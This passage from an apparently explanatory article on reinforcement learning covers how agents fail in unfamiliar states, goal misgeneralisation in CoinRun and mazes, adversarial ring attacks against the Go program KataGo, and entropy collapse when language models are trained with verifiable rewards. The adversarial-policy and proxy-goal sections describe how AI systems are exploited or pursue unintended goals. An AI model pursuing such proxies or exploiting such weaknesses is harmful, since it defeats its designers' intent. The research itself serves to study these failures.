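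To check whether the changed games were simply harder, Witty and colleagues trained new agents on each version. These agents earned 77% of the normal reward with filled segments and 90% with new starting positions, so most of the original agent's drop in reward on those two versions came from its training. With enemies removed, even the new agents earned only 14% of the normal reward, so a low score in that version is weak evidence of poor generalisation.

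More training made the problem slightly worse. Versions of the agent saved before training had converged did a little better in the changed games than the final version, though they earned less in the normal game. This fits the Frozen T-Maze results. Agents that began each training episode with 50 random actions improved much more.

Amidar is easy to memorise because its start and routes are fixed, and Witty and colleagues tested only one family of networks. Later researchers handed control from one agent to another in more games and with simulated robots.

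### Taking over from another agent

In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) trained 160 agents to control four simulated robots. They then started each agent from states that other successful agents had reached. An agent failed if its robot fell over or otherwise ended the episode early.

Starting a test with a robot that is already falling would be unfair, so Lan and colleagues took their test states from each agent's better episodes. They recorded 200 episodes per agent, kept the 100 with the highest returns and took five states from each of those episodes. The agents that had produced these states almost always continued successfully from them, so the states were recoverable.

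The table shows failure rates when both agents learned with the same method from different random seeds. TD3 is another standard method for controlling robots. The figures in brackets are the failure rates of the agents that produced the states.

| Robot | SAC | TD3 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 38.0% (0.9%) | 60.5% (0.6%) | 81.6% (3.9%) |
| Walker2d, with two legs | 26.9% (0.8%) | 36.9% (0.3%) | 70.1% (0.0%) |
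| Hopper, with one leg | 32.6% (0.4%) | 19.8% (0.5%) | 56.5% (0.9%) |
| Ant, with four legs | 2.7% (0.6%) | 10.0% (1.1%) | 3.5% (1.0%) |

Failure rates also varied widely between individual agents. For SAC on the humanoid, the standard deviation was 34 percentage points. The highest average failure rate, 96.2%, came from TD3 agents that took over from agents trained with a version of PPO designed to tolerate observation errors. Agents trained with that version of PPO still failed in 77% of states from others trained the same way.

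Each agent kept its robot balanced in its own characteristic posture. An agent taking over from another first had to change the robot's posture, which it had little or no practice doing. Suau and colleagues interpret these failures as a simple form of policy confounding, because an agent that always sees one posture can come to depend on its details. The experiment doesn't show whether the agents had forgotten how to recover from other postures or had never learned.

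The results of one remedy suggest that old experience was at least useful. Lan and colleagues added self-trajectory augmentation to SAC. This method saves states from the agent's earlier training where the next 50 rewards were high. It starts some later episodes from a saved state, choosing the one with the lowest current value estimate among a few candidates.

On the humanoid, this reduced the failure rate from 38.0% to 5.8% with states from other SAC agents, and from 83.8% to 25.2% with states from the PPO version designed to tolerate errors. Performance from the normal start didn't get worse, and the number of training steps stayed the same. The improvements on the other two robots are less certain, because two tables in the paper give different failure rates, 7.3% or 9.6% for Walker2d and 9.8% or 14.1% for Hopper.

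The failure rate on the humanoid depended on the choice of saved states. Picking them at random reduced it only to 19.7%. Starting from states produced by a single other agent raised it to 55.7%, possibly because the new agent adapted too closely to that agent's movements. Using states from 16 other agents reduced it to 13.2% but required much more training in total.

An agent's value estimates can give some warning of failure. SAC's average estimate on the humanoid was 590 in its own states. In states from other SAC agents, it was 305 where the agent went on to succeed and 103 where it failed. The estimates for these two groups overlapped, so a low value doesn't reliably predict a fall. In Amidar, the estimates for unfamiliar states were always too high, so a normal-looking estimate doesn't show that a state is safe.

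### Where networks do generalise

Many agents perform well in states outside their usual path. On the four-legged Ant, agents trained with each method had an average failure rate of 10% or less, whichever method had trained the agent they took over from. Lan and colleagues attribute this to the robot being harder to tip over. Even on the humanoid, SAC agents succeeded in 62% of the states reached by other SAC agents. In those states, they earned an average return of 2,733, compared with 2,743 for the agents that had reached them.

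There is also some evidence that skills transfer to tasks an agent hasn't practised. In the parking experiment, agents that had trained only on perpendicular parking became slightly better at parking at 25°. The angles are similar, so some of the same movements work. But sharing weights between the two tasks didn't stop PPO from losing its skill at perpendicular parking as soon as it began training on the 25° task.

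How good a guess is depends partly on whether the usual action also works in the new state. In the grid, going straight is a good choice in B3 but a bad one in B4, even though B4 is right next to a cell where going straight earns the full reward. A bad guess also does more harm in some tasks than in others. A four-legged robot can take several poor steps and recover, while an agent on the wrong path in the Frozen T-Maze walks to the wrong goal.

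## How the failures appear when deployment differs from training

A failure in a rare state does little harm while the state stays rare. But after deployment, the agent may encounter that state much more often, or encounter states that never occurred in training.

### Reweighting the failure rate

The failure rate in training is F = Σ pᵢ · fᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of episodes in group i and fᵢ is how often the agent fails in that group. If the groups have shares qᵢ in deployment, and the agent fails in each group as often as before, the new failure rate is

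F′ = Σ qᵢ · fᵢ

If an agent always fails in a situation that arises in 0.1% of training episodes but succeeds in all other episodes, its success rate in training is 99.9%. If the same situation arises in 5% of deployment episodes, the success rate falls to 95%. The failure rate is then fifty times higher, although the agent has not changed.

Another agent might fail in 0.1% of episodes of every kind. It would also succeed 99.9% of the time in training, so the training success rate doesn't distinguish the two agents. But this agent would still succeed 99.9% of the time in deployment, whatever the mix of situations.

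There is an upper limit on how much worse things can get. Let w be the largest ratio qᵢ / pᵢ among all groups. Each term qᵢ · fᵢ equals (qᵢ / pᵢ) · pᵢ · fᵢ, so it is at most w times the matching term in F. Adding up the terms gives

F′ ≤ w · F

In the example, w is 50 and F is 0.1%, so the limit is 5%, which the agent reaches. The limit is often too pessimistic. For an agent that fails 2% of the time in training, the same shift gives a limit of 100%. But because there are only two groups here, its failure rate in deployment can be at most 6.8%, of which 5% comes from the rare situation and 1.8% from all the others.

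If a situation never arises in training, pᵢ is 0 and the ratio is infinite, so the limit guarantees nothing. In the five-by-five grid, no training episode starts in A1. An agent could have a perfect record in training and still fail every time it starts there. If 5% of deployment episodes start in A1, it fails in 5% of them overall, and if all of them do, it always fails. The limit can allow for this with an extra term:

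F′ ≤ w · F + q₀

Here q₀ is the share of deployment episodes with situations that never arose in training, and w covers only the other groups. A higher success rate in training lowers F but does not change q₀.

These formulas assume that each group's failure rate is the same before and after release. That is more plausible for a narrow group, such as episodes that start in A1, than for a broad one, such as driving at night, where deployment may bring harder cases.

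### Where the differences come from

Episodes may start in different places. The Amidar agent described earlier mostly stood still when researchers moved its starting position.

The environment may also respond differently to the same actions, as the ice did in the Frozen T-Maze. A gust of wind or a worn motor can have the same effect on a robot. The agent takes the same actions as in training but ends up in states it had stopped visiting.

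Changing only how often familiar objects appear can still create combinations that the agent never met in training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent in mazes with keys and chests. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so there were no spare keys and every key was worth collecting. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. There the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory display in the corner of the screen.

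People and other programs can also lead an agent into unfamiliar states, by accident or on purpose. The agent's own mistakes can take it there too, even if nothing else has changed.

### How one mistake leads to more

In imitation learning, a program learns to copy an expert's action in each state. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains how such mistakes can arise because the training data contain only states that the expert visits.

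Suppose the learner picks a wrong action with probability δ in the states the expert visits. If it always returned to those states immediately after a mistake, it would make δ · n mistakes on average in n steps. But a mistake may take it to a state the expert never entered, where it has learned nothing and may well make another mistake. An earlier theorem by Ross and Bagnell shows that if each step costs at most 1, the learner's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most n² · δ. On some tasks, the extra cost does grow with the square of n.

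The table compares the two extremes for δ = 0.1%. In the last column, the learner gets every action wrong after its first mistake.

| Steps per episode | Average mistakes if the learner recovers at once | Average mistakes if it never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 |

Doubling the episode length from 100 to 200 steps doubles the mistakes in the middle column and nearly quadruples those in the last column.

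Ross and colleagues also prove a better limit for a learner whose error rate is δ in the states it reaches itself. The extra cost is at most u · n · δ, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. u is small in a task where an expert could get back on course within a few steps, but next to a cliff it may be so large that the new limit is no better than the old one.

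Their method for achieving this is DAgger, short for "Dataset Aggregation":

1. The expert performs the task, and the program learns to copy the recorded actions.
2. The program performs the task itself, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken.
3. The program adds these examples to all the earlier ones, learns from the whole set, and goes back to step 2.

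The expert therefore shows the program how to recover from its own mistakes. Ross and colleagues tested this in a racing game, Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space. A program trained only on a human's laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were so similar that none showed how to recover. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds of about one lap each, and never fell off after 15.

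In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The program that copied it often got stuck up against obstacles because it had no examples of what to do there. Programs trained with DAgger got stuck in the same places in early rounds, but the expert then gave them the right action, and they eventually learned to get free. The best version travelled an average distance of 3,030 on stages about 4,250 long.

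DAgger helped less with handwriting recognition, where it raised accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%. The program uses its guess for one letter to help identify the next, but a wrong guess changes only a small part of the input, so errors had less chance to build up.

A reinforcement learning agent trains in states that its own actions lead to, so its failure rate in training includes the consequences of its own mistakes. But once it is competent and explores less, it makes few mistakes to recover from. Deployment may then put it in situations where it has to recover. If the agent has a 0.1% chance of being knocked off course at each step, this happens at least once in 9.5% of 100-step episodes and 63% of 1,000-step episodes. An agent that can recover may be barely affected, but one that never learned to recover, or has forgotten how, could fail in all of those episodes after a perfect record in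 training. The closest experimental evidence for this is the walking robots that fell when they took over from other agents.

DAgger wouldn't fully solve this problem, because it misses states that the learner reaches only in deployment. It also needs an expert who can label the states that the learner reaches during training.

### Getting stuck or going to the wrong place

The program stuck against an obstacle in Super Mario Bros. could no longer play competently. Other agents stay competent in a new environment but pursue the wrong goal, a failure Langosco and colleagues call goal misgeneralisation.

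Langosco and colleagues' main example is CoinRun, a video game with automatically generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward, 10, and ends the episode. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. In tests, the researchers placed it at random in spots the agent could reach. The agent generally ignored the coin and skilfully made its way to the end of the level.

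"Move right" was a proxy, a goal that leads to the same reward as the intended one in training but not elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues tested whether the agent was instead heading for the wall by replacing the wall with one the agent could pass through. The agent reached this wall 114 times and kept moving right every time.

The agent's value estimates did not signal the failure in advance. PPO, the learning method in these experiments, also trains a critic, which estimates the reward still to come. Over 950 images from the game, the critic's estimates were much higher near the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference. The estimates were highest next to the wall, but the agent tended to keep going, so the critic and the agent had learned different proxies from the same experience.

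Similar failures occurred in mazes. An agent trained with cheese always in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent, trained to reach a yellow diagonal line, chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 tests. This is a failure only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow objects, and the training target was always both.

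Langosco and colleagues propose a formal way to distinguish the two types of failure. They compare how probable an agent's path is if it is pursuing a goal with how probable it is if it is following an arbitrary policy without one. An agent with low reward whose path looks goal-directed has misgeneralised its goal. In a test on paths they had generated in a small grid, the path to the goal's old location had a probability above 99.9% of being goal-directed, compared with about 7% for the path of an agent that got stuck after its starting position changed. They say the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

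They also argue that pursuing the wrong goal may be more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent can reach arbitrarily bad states. That depends on the task, since a robot that falls over can do a lot of damage without pursuing any goal. But an agent that gets stuck is easier to notice than one that finishes every level without collecting the coin.

### When exploration helps an agent learn the right goal

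More random moves would not have prevented the failure in CoinRun. The coin is at the right end of every training level, so moving right always leads to it, and the agent could not have learned in training that moving right is the wrong goal. The same problem arises when the cheese is always in the corner during training.

Langosco and colleagues reduced these failures by varying the training levels. When they placed the coin randomly in just 2% of levels, agents missed it much less often in tests, and larger shares helped more. In the maze, they placed the cheese randomly within a region around the top right corner. Larger regions gave better results, but the agent still relied on location until the region was quite large.

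Exploration becomes useful once some training levels place the coin at random. If 2% of levels do, an agent that ignores the coin but always reaches the end still succeeds in at least 98% of levels. It learns that it is missing reward in the other levels only if it sometimes touches a coin on the way to the end. A rule that cuts exploration once the success rate reaches 98% could therefore lock in the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues did not vary the amount of exploration, so this is a prediction.

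When the agent's own routine creates the misleading link between goal and proxy, as in the Frozen T-Maze, exploration alone can break it. The remedy therefore depends on whether the link comes from the environment or from the agent's behaviour.

Training on varied environments may not stop an agent from learning a proxy goal if the agent maximises its average reward and the environments that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal are rare. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows that such an agent can come close to the best average reward while pursuing a proxy. Regret is the difference between the reward an agent gets in an environment and the most it could have got there. An agent that minimises its largest regret can't pursue a proxy in this way, because failure in a rare environment counts in full. In grid worlds, agents trained on randomly drawn environments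 still pursued proxies. Methods that choose training environments by regret did better, though they didn't always find the policy with the smallest worst-case regret.

### Opponents who look for weak spots

An opponent can choose which states an agent has to face. If it finds a position that the agent always loses and can reliably force that position, the position goes from appearing in almost no games to appearing in almost all of them.

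This happened to KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human at its normal settings. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program then searches ahead from the current position. The number of visits measures how much it searches before each move.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversary programs to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. Their first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and training it took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. It lost all 1,000 games against a version of KataGo with a simple rule against early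 passing.

Wang and colleagues trained a new adversary against KataGo with the passing rule added. The adversary got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The table shows results against KataGo without the passing rule.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Games the adversary won |
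|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo, but 10 million visits take over an hour per move even on expensive home computers. The website *Adversarial policies in Go*, which has records of the games, includes positions where KataGo missed the correct move with a billion visits.

The adversary is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs. Training it took a lot of computing power, about 14% as much as training KataGo. It also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, though it had not trained against either.

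### Defences and new attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers set 0.08% of its training games to start from positions where a ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but it won again after further training against the improved KataGo.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. They ran nine rounds in which an adversary learned to attack a copy of KataGo and the copy learned to defend itself. They also built a Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of network, to find out whether the type that KataGo used was to blame. New adversaries beat all three defences:

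| Defence | New attack | Visits per move by the defender | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker from the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
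| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions.

The defences made attacks harder. According to *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the same research, the ring attack on the December 2023 network won 27% of games at 65,536 visits. The separately trained attacker in the table won 4% when the defender used 4,096 visits.

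Each defender learned to beat the attacks it trained against, but not slightly different ones. KataGo's developer commented in a discussion of *Beyond the Board* that the attacks on the vision transformer and on the nine-round defender were both still ring attacks. Humans find the variants about equally easy to counter. Tseng and colleagues think that training against enough different attacks might work, because a defender needs little computing power to learn to stop any fixed attack. In their nine rounds, however, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to stop them.

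It isn't clear how vulnerable the current networks are. The latest published tests of KataGo's own defences against attack appear to have used its May 2024 network. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports that Ke Jie, a leading Chinese professional, claimed in a livestream that people can now beat the strongest Go programs by playing like a fool, even after giving them a nine-stone head start. The article includes no games to support this.

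In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone head start. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) describes the deciding game as calm, with Shin concentrating on territory. That looks like strong ordinary play, so we can learn little about the ring weakness from the result.

### A failure on a public server

KataGo has also failed outside the researchers' experiments. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert who worked on Wang and colleagues' paper, learned the ring attack by studying the adversary's games. On KGS, a public Go server, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that other people ran. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used the attack against several other programs.

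Ring positions were probably scarce in KataGo's training, since adding them to 0.08% of its games was enough to stop the original adversary. They also seem to have been scarce in ordinary use. People had played against KataGo and analysed games with it since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. KataGo earned its high rank against opponents who didn't try to create these positions.

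Nobody has shown that reduced exploration played a part in this failure. Tseng and colleagues suggest that playing only against an identical opponent "may discourage exploration" and leave a program with a method of judging groups of stones that fails when they form a ring. Their vision transformer had the same weakness, which makes the training process a more likely cause than the type of network, but they didn't test how exploration affects the weakness. Murphy warns that a program can adapt too closely to its current self, and recommends keeping old versions as opponents. Testing the role of exploration would require training Go programs that differ only in how much they explore, then attacking each with newly trained adversaries.

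## How reinforcement learning narrows what language-model agents try

Language models also learn by trial and error, but their training usually has no ε to lower. A model explores only because it samples its answers at random, and this randomness shrinks as training makes rewarded answers more likely.

### Training with automatically checked answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. If the agent uses tools, the state also includes their output, such as search results. The policy gives every possible token a probability, and the program samples the next token from those probabilities.

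In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each finished answer. A maths answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the known solution, and code earns 1 if it passes its tests. Anything else earns 0.

GRPO, a widely used training method, samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares them with each other. The advantage of an answer with reward r is

A = (r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

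The group average does the job of V(s) in the earlier definition of advantage, so the program doesn't need a separate network to estimate values. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. Training then makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely. For groups of eight:

| Correct answers | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
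|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 of 8 | 1 | −1 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | – |

### Entropy collapse

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on maths and coding problems. Without measures to prevent it, policy entropy dropped sharply at the start and kept falling towards zero. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the improvement in test scores came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. The last two thirds of training produced less than 7% of the improvement.

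Cui and colleagues found that a simple curve links the test score R to the entropy H:

R = −a · exp(H) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data, but three different learning methods gave the same curve. The score reaches its ceiling, b − a, when entropy reaches 0. For example, with a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, a fall in entropy from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the score from 37% to 48%, and a further fall to 0 adds only two more percentage points. After fitting the curve to the first 36 steps of training, Cui and colleagues predicted scores over the next 200 steps with a typical error of about one percentage point.

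The curve describes training without entropy control and doesn't show that a model must lose entropy to improve. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) kept entropy near its starting level throughout training. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems, still rose and ended higher than in a run where entropy collapsed. Cui and colleagues mention other work, with different models or data, in which entropy behaved differently.

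### Why common answers crowd out rare ones

Cui and colleagues explain the collapse with a formula for how one update changes the entropy in a state:

change in H ≈ −η · Cov( log π(a | s), π(a | s) · A(s, a) )

Here η is the learning rate and Cov is the covariance. Entropy falls when the covariance is positive, which happens when likely actions also tend to have high advantages. It rises when an unlikely action turns out to be good.

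Suppose a model chooses between two continuations with probabilities of 90% and 10%, so the entropy is 0.325. An update with η = 1 lowers the entropy to 0.291 if only the likely continuation is correct, and raises it to 0.362 if only the unlikely one is. A model that is already fairly good is usually in the first case. Cui and colleagues measured a positive covariance throughout training, and it was larger on easy prompts than on hard ones.

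The same mechanism can remove correct answers. In the simplest version of the method, an update changes an action's logit by η · π(a | s) · A(s, a). Two correct methods of solving a problem have the same advantage, but the logit of the more common one rises faster because the model uses it more often. Suppose a model starts with a 60% chance of using one correct method, a 30% chance of using another and a 10% chance of getting the answer wrong. Repeated small updates lead to these probabilities:

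| Wrong answers | Common correct method | Less common correct method |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 30% |
| 1% | 79% | 20% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 9% |

The success rate rises from 90% to 99.9%, while the less common method loses more than two thirds of its share even though it works just as well. This calculation treats the choice as a single action with its own logits. In a real model, answers share weights and many tokens, so the numbers will differ.

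Jin and colleagues conclude that tokens with positive advantages are the main cause of entropy collapse. *UloRL* (2025) attributes the collapse more specifically to tokens in correct answers that the model already predicts with high confidence. Leaving those tokens out of the updates made entropy rise instead of fall in all three models tested. This fits the covariance formula, because correct but unlikely tokens also have positive advantages, but making them more likely raises entropy.

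Training on tokens with negative advantages can also reduce entropy. In the 90–10 example, it does so by lowering the probability of the unlikely wrong continuation. Jin and colleagues saw the worst collapse when they let training reduce the probability of unlikely tokens in wrong answers further than usual.

A small number of tokens cause most of the narrowing. At the first training step of one model, covariance averaged 0.003 over all tokens but 5.65 over the top 0.02%. The few tokens where an answer could take a different direction matter much more than the rest, which leave little choice.

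### How success removes the learning signal

If a model fails on a prompt 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight contain no failure and, like the all-correct groups in Kim and colleagues' experiment, teach the model nothing. The same is true of groups in which all eight answers are wrong. The table shows how often a group contains both correct and wrong answers:

| Chance of a correct answer | Mixed groups of 8 | Mixed groups of 32 |
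|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | practically all |
| 10% or 90% | 57% | 97% |
| 1% or 99% | 8% | 28% |
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 0.8% | 3% |

Cui and colleagues discard prompts whose answers are all correct or all wrong. Those answers would not have changed the model, so nothing is lost at that step, and every prompt left in the batch contributes to training. With eight answers per group, a prompt with a 1% failure rate produces a mixed group about once in 13 tries. When it does, the single wrong answer counts seven times as much as each correct one. But a program that permanently removed a prompt after one perfect group would usually remove this one before the model had failed on it.

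The bottom rows matter more for prompts the model nearly always gets wrong. Two models can both have a success rate of 99% but differ in whether they keep learning. If the first fails 1% of the time on every prompt, 8% of its groups are mixed and it continues to learn. If the second always fails on one prompt in a hundred and always succeeds on the rest, none of its groups are mixed, so it will learn nothing from more training on the same prompts. The effect resembles that of a performance trigger, although nobody has written a rule to cut exploration.

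The second model could start learning again if it occasionally found a correct answer to a prompt it now fails on. It is less likely to find one as its answers become less varied, so entropy collapse and the missing learning signal make each other worse.

### A search agent that stopped exploring

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes this narrowing in an agent that answers questions by writing search queries and reading the results. The agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps. If every token were a choice between two options, the probability of the less likely option would have fallen from about 5% to just over 1%.

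According to Verma, the agent settled on its usual phrasing, search queries and first guesses. The answers in each group became so similar that they earned similar rewards, which shrank the advantages and stalled learning. The training run didn't crash, and the reward could still look acceptable. Verma argues that continuing to train makes this worse, because each step reinforces the same narrow behaviour.

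This is one run with a model of 4 billion parameters. Verma logged the entropy at the start and the end but interpolated the curve between them, so the run doesn't show how fast entropy fell at each stage. It also doesn't establish that low entropy caused the stall, since an agent that has learned all it can from its prompts would also have low entropy and stall.

### What the model can still find with many tries

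Researchers often measure the variety of a model's useful answers with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each try, its pass@k for that problem is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and the score for a benchmark is the average over all problems.

Suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 5% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Averaged over the two problems, its pass@1, or ordinary accuracy, rises from 17.5% to 45%, but its pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts succeeds, falls from 98% to 50%.

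Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained using verifiable rewards, on maths problems, coding problems and problems that include images. The trained models did better when given a few tries at each problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of tries grew. On Minerva, a maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 tries.

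The gap widened during training. In one run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. After training, a model solved more problems nearly every time, but the number of problems it never solved also rose. On AIME 2024, the base model could also solve almost every problem that the trained model could.

Lower entropy explains only part of this narrowing. When Yue and colleagues raised the sampling temperature of a trained model until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Adding randomness after training apparently doesn't bring back the solutions that training removed. Sampling 32 answers per prompt during training instead of 8 also helped slightly, but the base model still scored higher at large k.

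### Objections to pass@k

A model that guesses can get a high pass@k without being able to solve anything. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers. Guessing among them at random would produce the right answer within 128 tries 98.7% of the time. The base model in the paper's experiments reached a pass@k of 100% with 8,192 tries.

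They propose a measure called Cover@τ, which is the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its tries. They also prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ, with weights

k · (1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹

For k = 256, values of τ below 1% receive 92% of the weight, so pass@256 depends mainly on whether a model ever solves a problem and hardly at all on how reliably it does.

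The ranking of the models depends on the measure used. Dragoi and colleagues trained models on five kinds of maths problem and tested them on altered versions of those problems. The base model solved 14.9% of the problems at least a fifth of the time, but only 1.1% at least four fifths of the time. A model trained with GRPO scored 22.7% and 12.0% on the same two measures.

Guessing can't explain all of Yue and colleagues' results, though. The base models also overtook the trained ones on coding problems, where a random guess has almost no chance of passing the tests. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the base model could solve in one maths benchmark. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one correct answer had sound reasoning.

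Training may not always narrow the range of problems a model can solve. Dragoi and colleagues cite later work in which the range grew in some domains and shrank in others. Yue and colleagues found that longer training lowered pass@256 in their runs, but they leave open whether training on a much larger scale could eventually take a model beyond its base model's abilities. They also found that a model can gain new abilities by learning from a stronger model's written solutions.

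Both measures are relevant to rare failures. A user normally gets one answer, so a solution that the model finds once in 256 tries is almost useless in deployment. But during training, the same solution turns up in about 3% of groups of eight attempts, and training can make it more likely each time, unless its probability has already fallen to zero.

### Raising the clipping limit

GRPO normally limits how far a round of updates can change each token's probability. With the usual setting of 0.2, a token in a correct answer is no longer reinforced once its probability reaches 1.2 times its value at the start of the round. This hardly affects a token at 90%, which can't rise that much anyway, but it slows the rise of rare tokens. A token that starts at 0.1% needs about 34 rounds at the maximum rate to reach 50%.

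DAPO, a variant of GRPO, raises the upper limit to 0.28, which shortens this to about 25 rounds. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, the higher limit prevented entropy collapse and made entropy rise. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) likewise find in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* that clipping at the upper limit lowers entropy and clipping at the lower limit raises it.

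Others had less success with the higher limit. Cui and colleagues found that it helped early on but later made training unstable, and test scores declined. In Verma's search agent, it only delayed the collapse, so a designer who stops a test run too early could think it had prevented the collapse. The number of updates per batch may explain some of the difference. Cui and colleagues made eight, whereas Jin and colleagues made at most four in their experiments on the limit. Jin and colleagues also found that more updates amplified both increases and decreases in entropy.

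### Controlling entropy directly

The traditional remedy is an entropy bonus in the training objective. Cui and colleagues tried four weights for it. At 0.0001 and 0.001 it had little effect, and at 0.01 entropy exploded. A weight of 0.005 kept entropy stable but gave no better test scores than other methods. Verma also had trouble tuning the bonus for the search agent, which either collapsed or produced incoherent text.

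An entropy bonus works better when its weight adjusts during training. In the run where Jin and colleagues kept entropy near its starting level, the program raised the weight slightly after each step where entropy was below the target and lowered it after each step where entropy was above. The bonus applied only when entropy was below the target. Unlike the rules that respond to success, this one restores exploration whenever entropy falls below the target, even when the success rate is high.

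Raising the sampling temperature is simpler, but *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites evidence that it only postpones the collapse.

Cui and colleagues instead target the few tokens with very high covariance. Their Clip-Cov method randomly selects some of these tokens, about 2 in every 10,000 tokens overall, and leaves them out of each update. KL-Cov penalises changes to the probabilities of the tokens with the highest covariance. After entropy levelled off under GRPO, it remained more than ten times as high under KL-Cov. The table shows average scores on seven maths benchmarks, and scores on AIME 2024 for the larger model.

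| Method | Average, 7 billion parameters | Average, 32 billion parameters | AIME 2024, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% | 21.8% |
| Higher clipping limit | 38.8% | 47.2% | 35.6% |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% | 32.3% |
| KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% | 36.8% |

These averages differ slightly from the plain means of the paper's seven scores, which put Clip-Cov ahead of KL-Cov on the smaller model. Both methods beat GRPO on either average. Combining Clip-Cov with the higher clipping limit was the first change that kept the entropy of Verma's search agent stable.

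Higher entropy doesn't always improve a model's performance. Cui and colleagues held entropy at different levels and found no relationship between the level and performance. Jin and colleagues trained a model on maths alone, and its coding scores tended to be higher when its entropy was lower.

### Rewarding unusual answers

Training can also include a bonus for unusual answers. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), methods that favour answers the model has seldom given before, or varied answers within a batch, reduce entropy collapse and improve accuracy. Such a bonus depends on the final answer, so the model can't get it by rewording a familiar solution.

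A related bonus, given for correct answers to which the model assigns low probability, did poorly in Dragoi and colleagues' comparison. On the altered maths problems, the model trained with this bonus scored 17.0%, slightly below GRPO's 17.9%. On a separate algebra test, it scored 44.0%, compared with 59.7% for GRPO and 49.7% for the base model. A bonus for correct answers also can't help with a prompt that the model always gets wrong.

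### Narrower answers and rare situations

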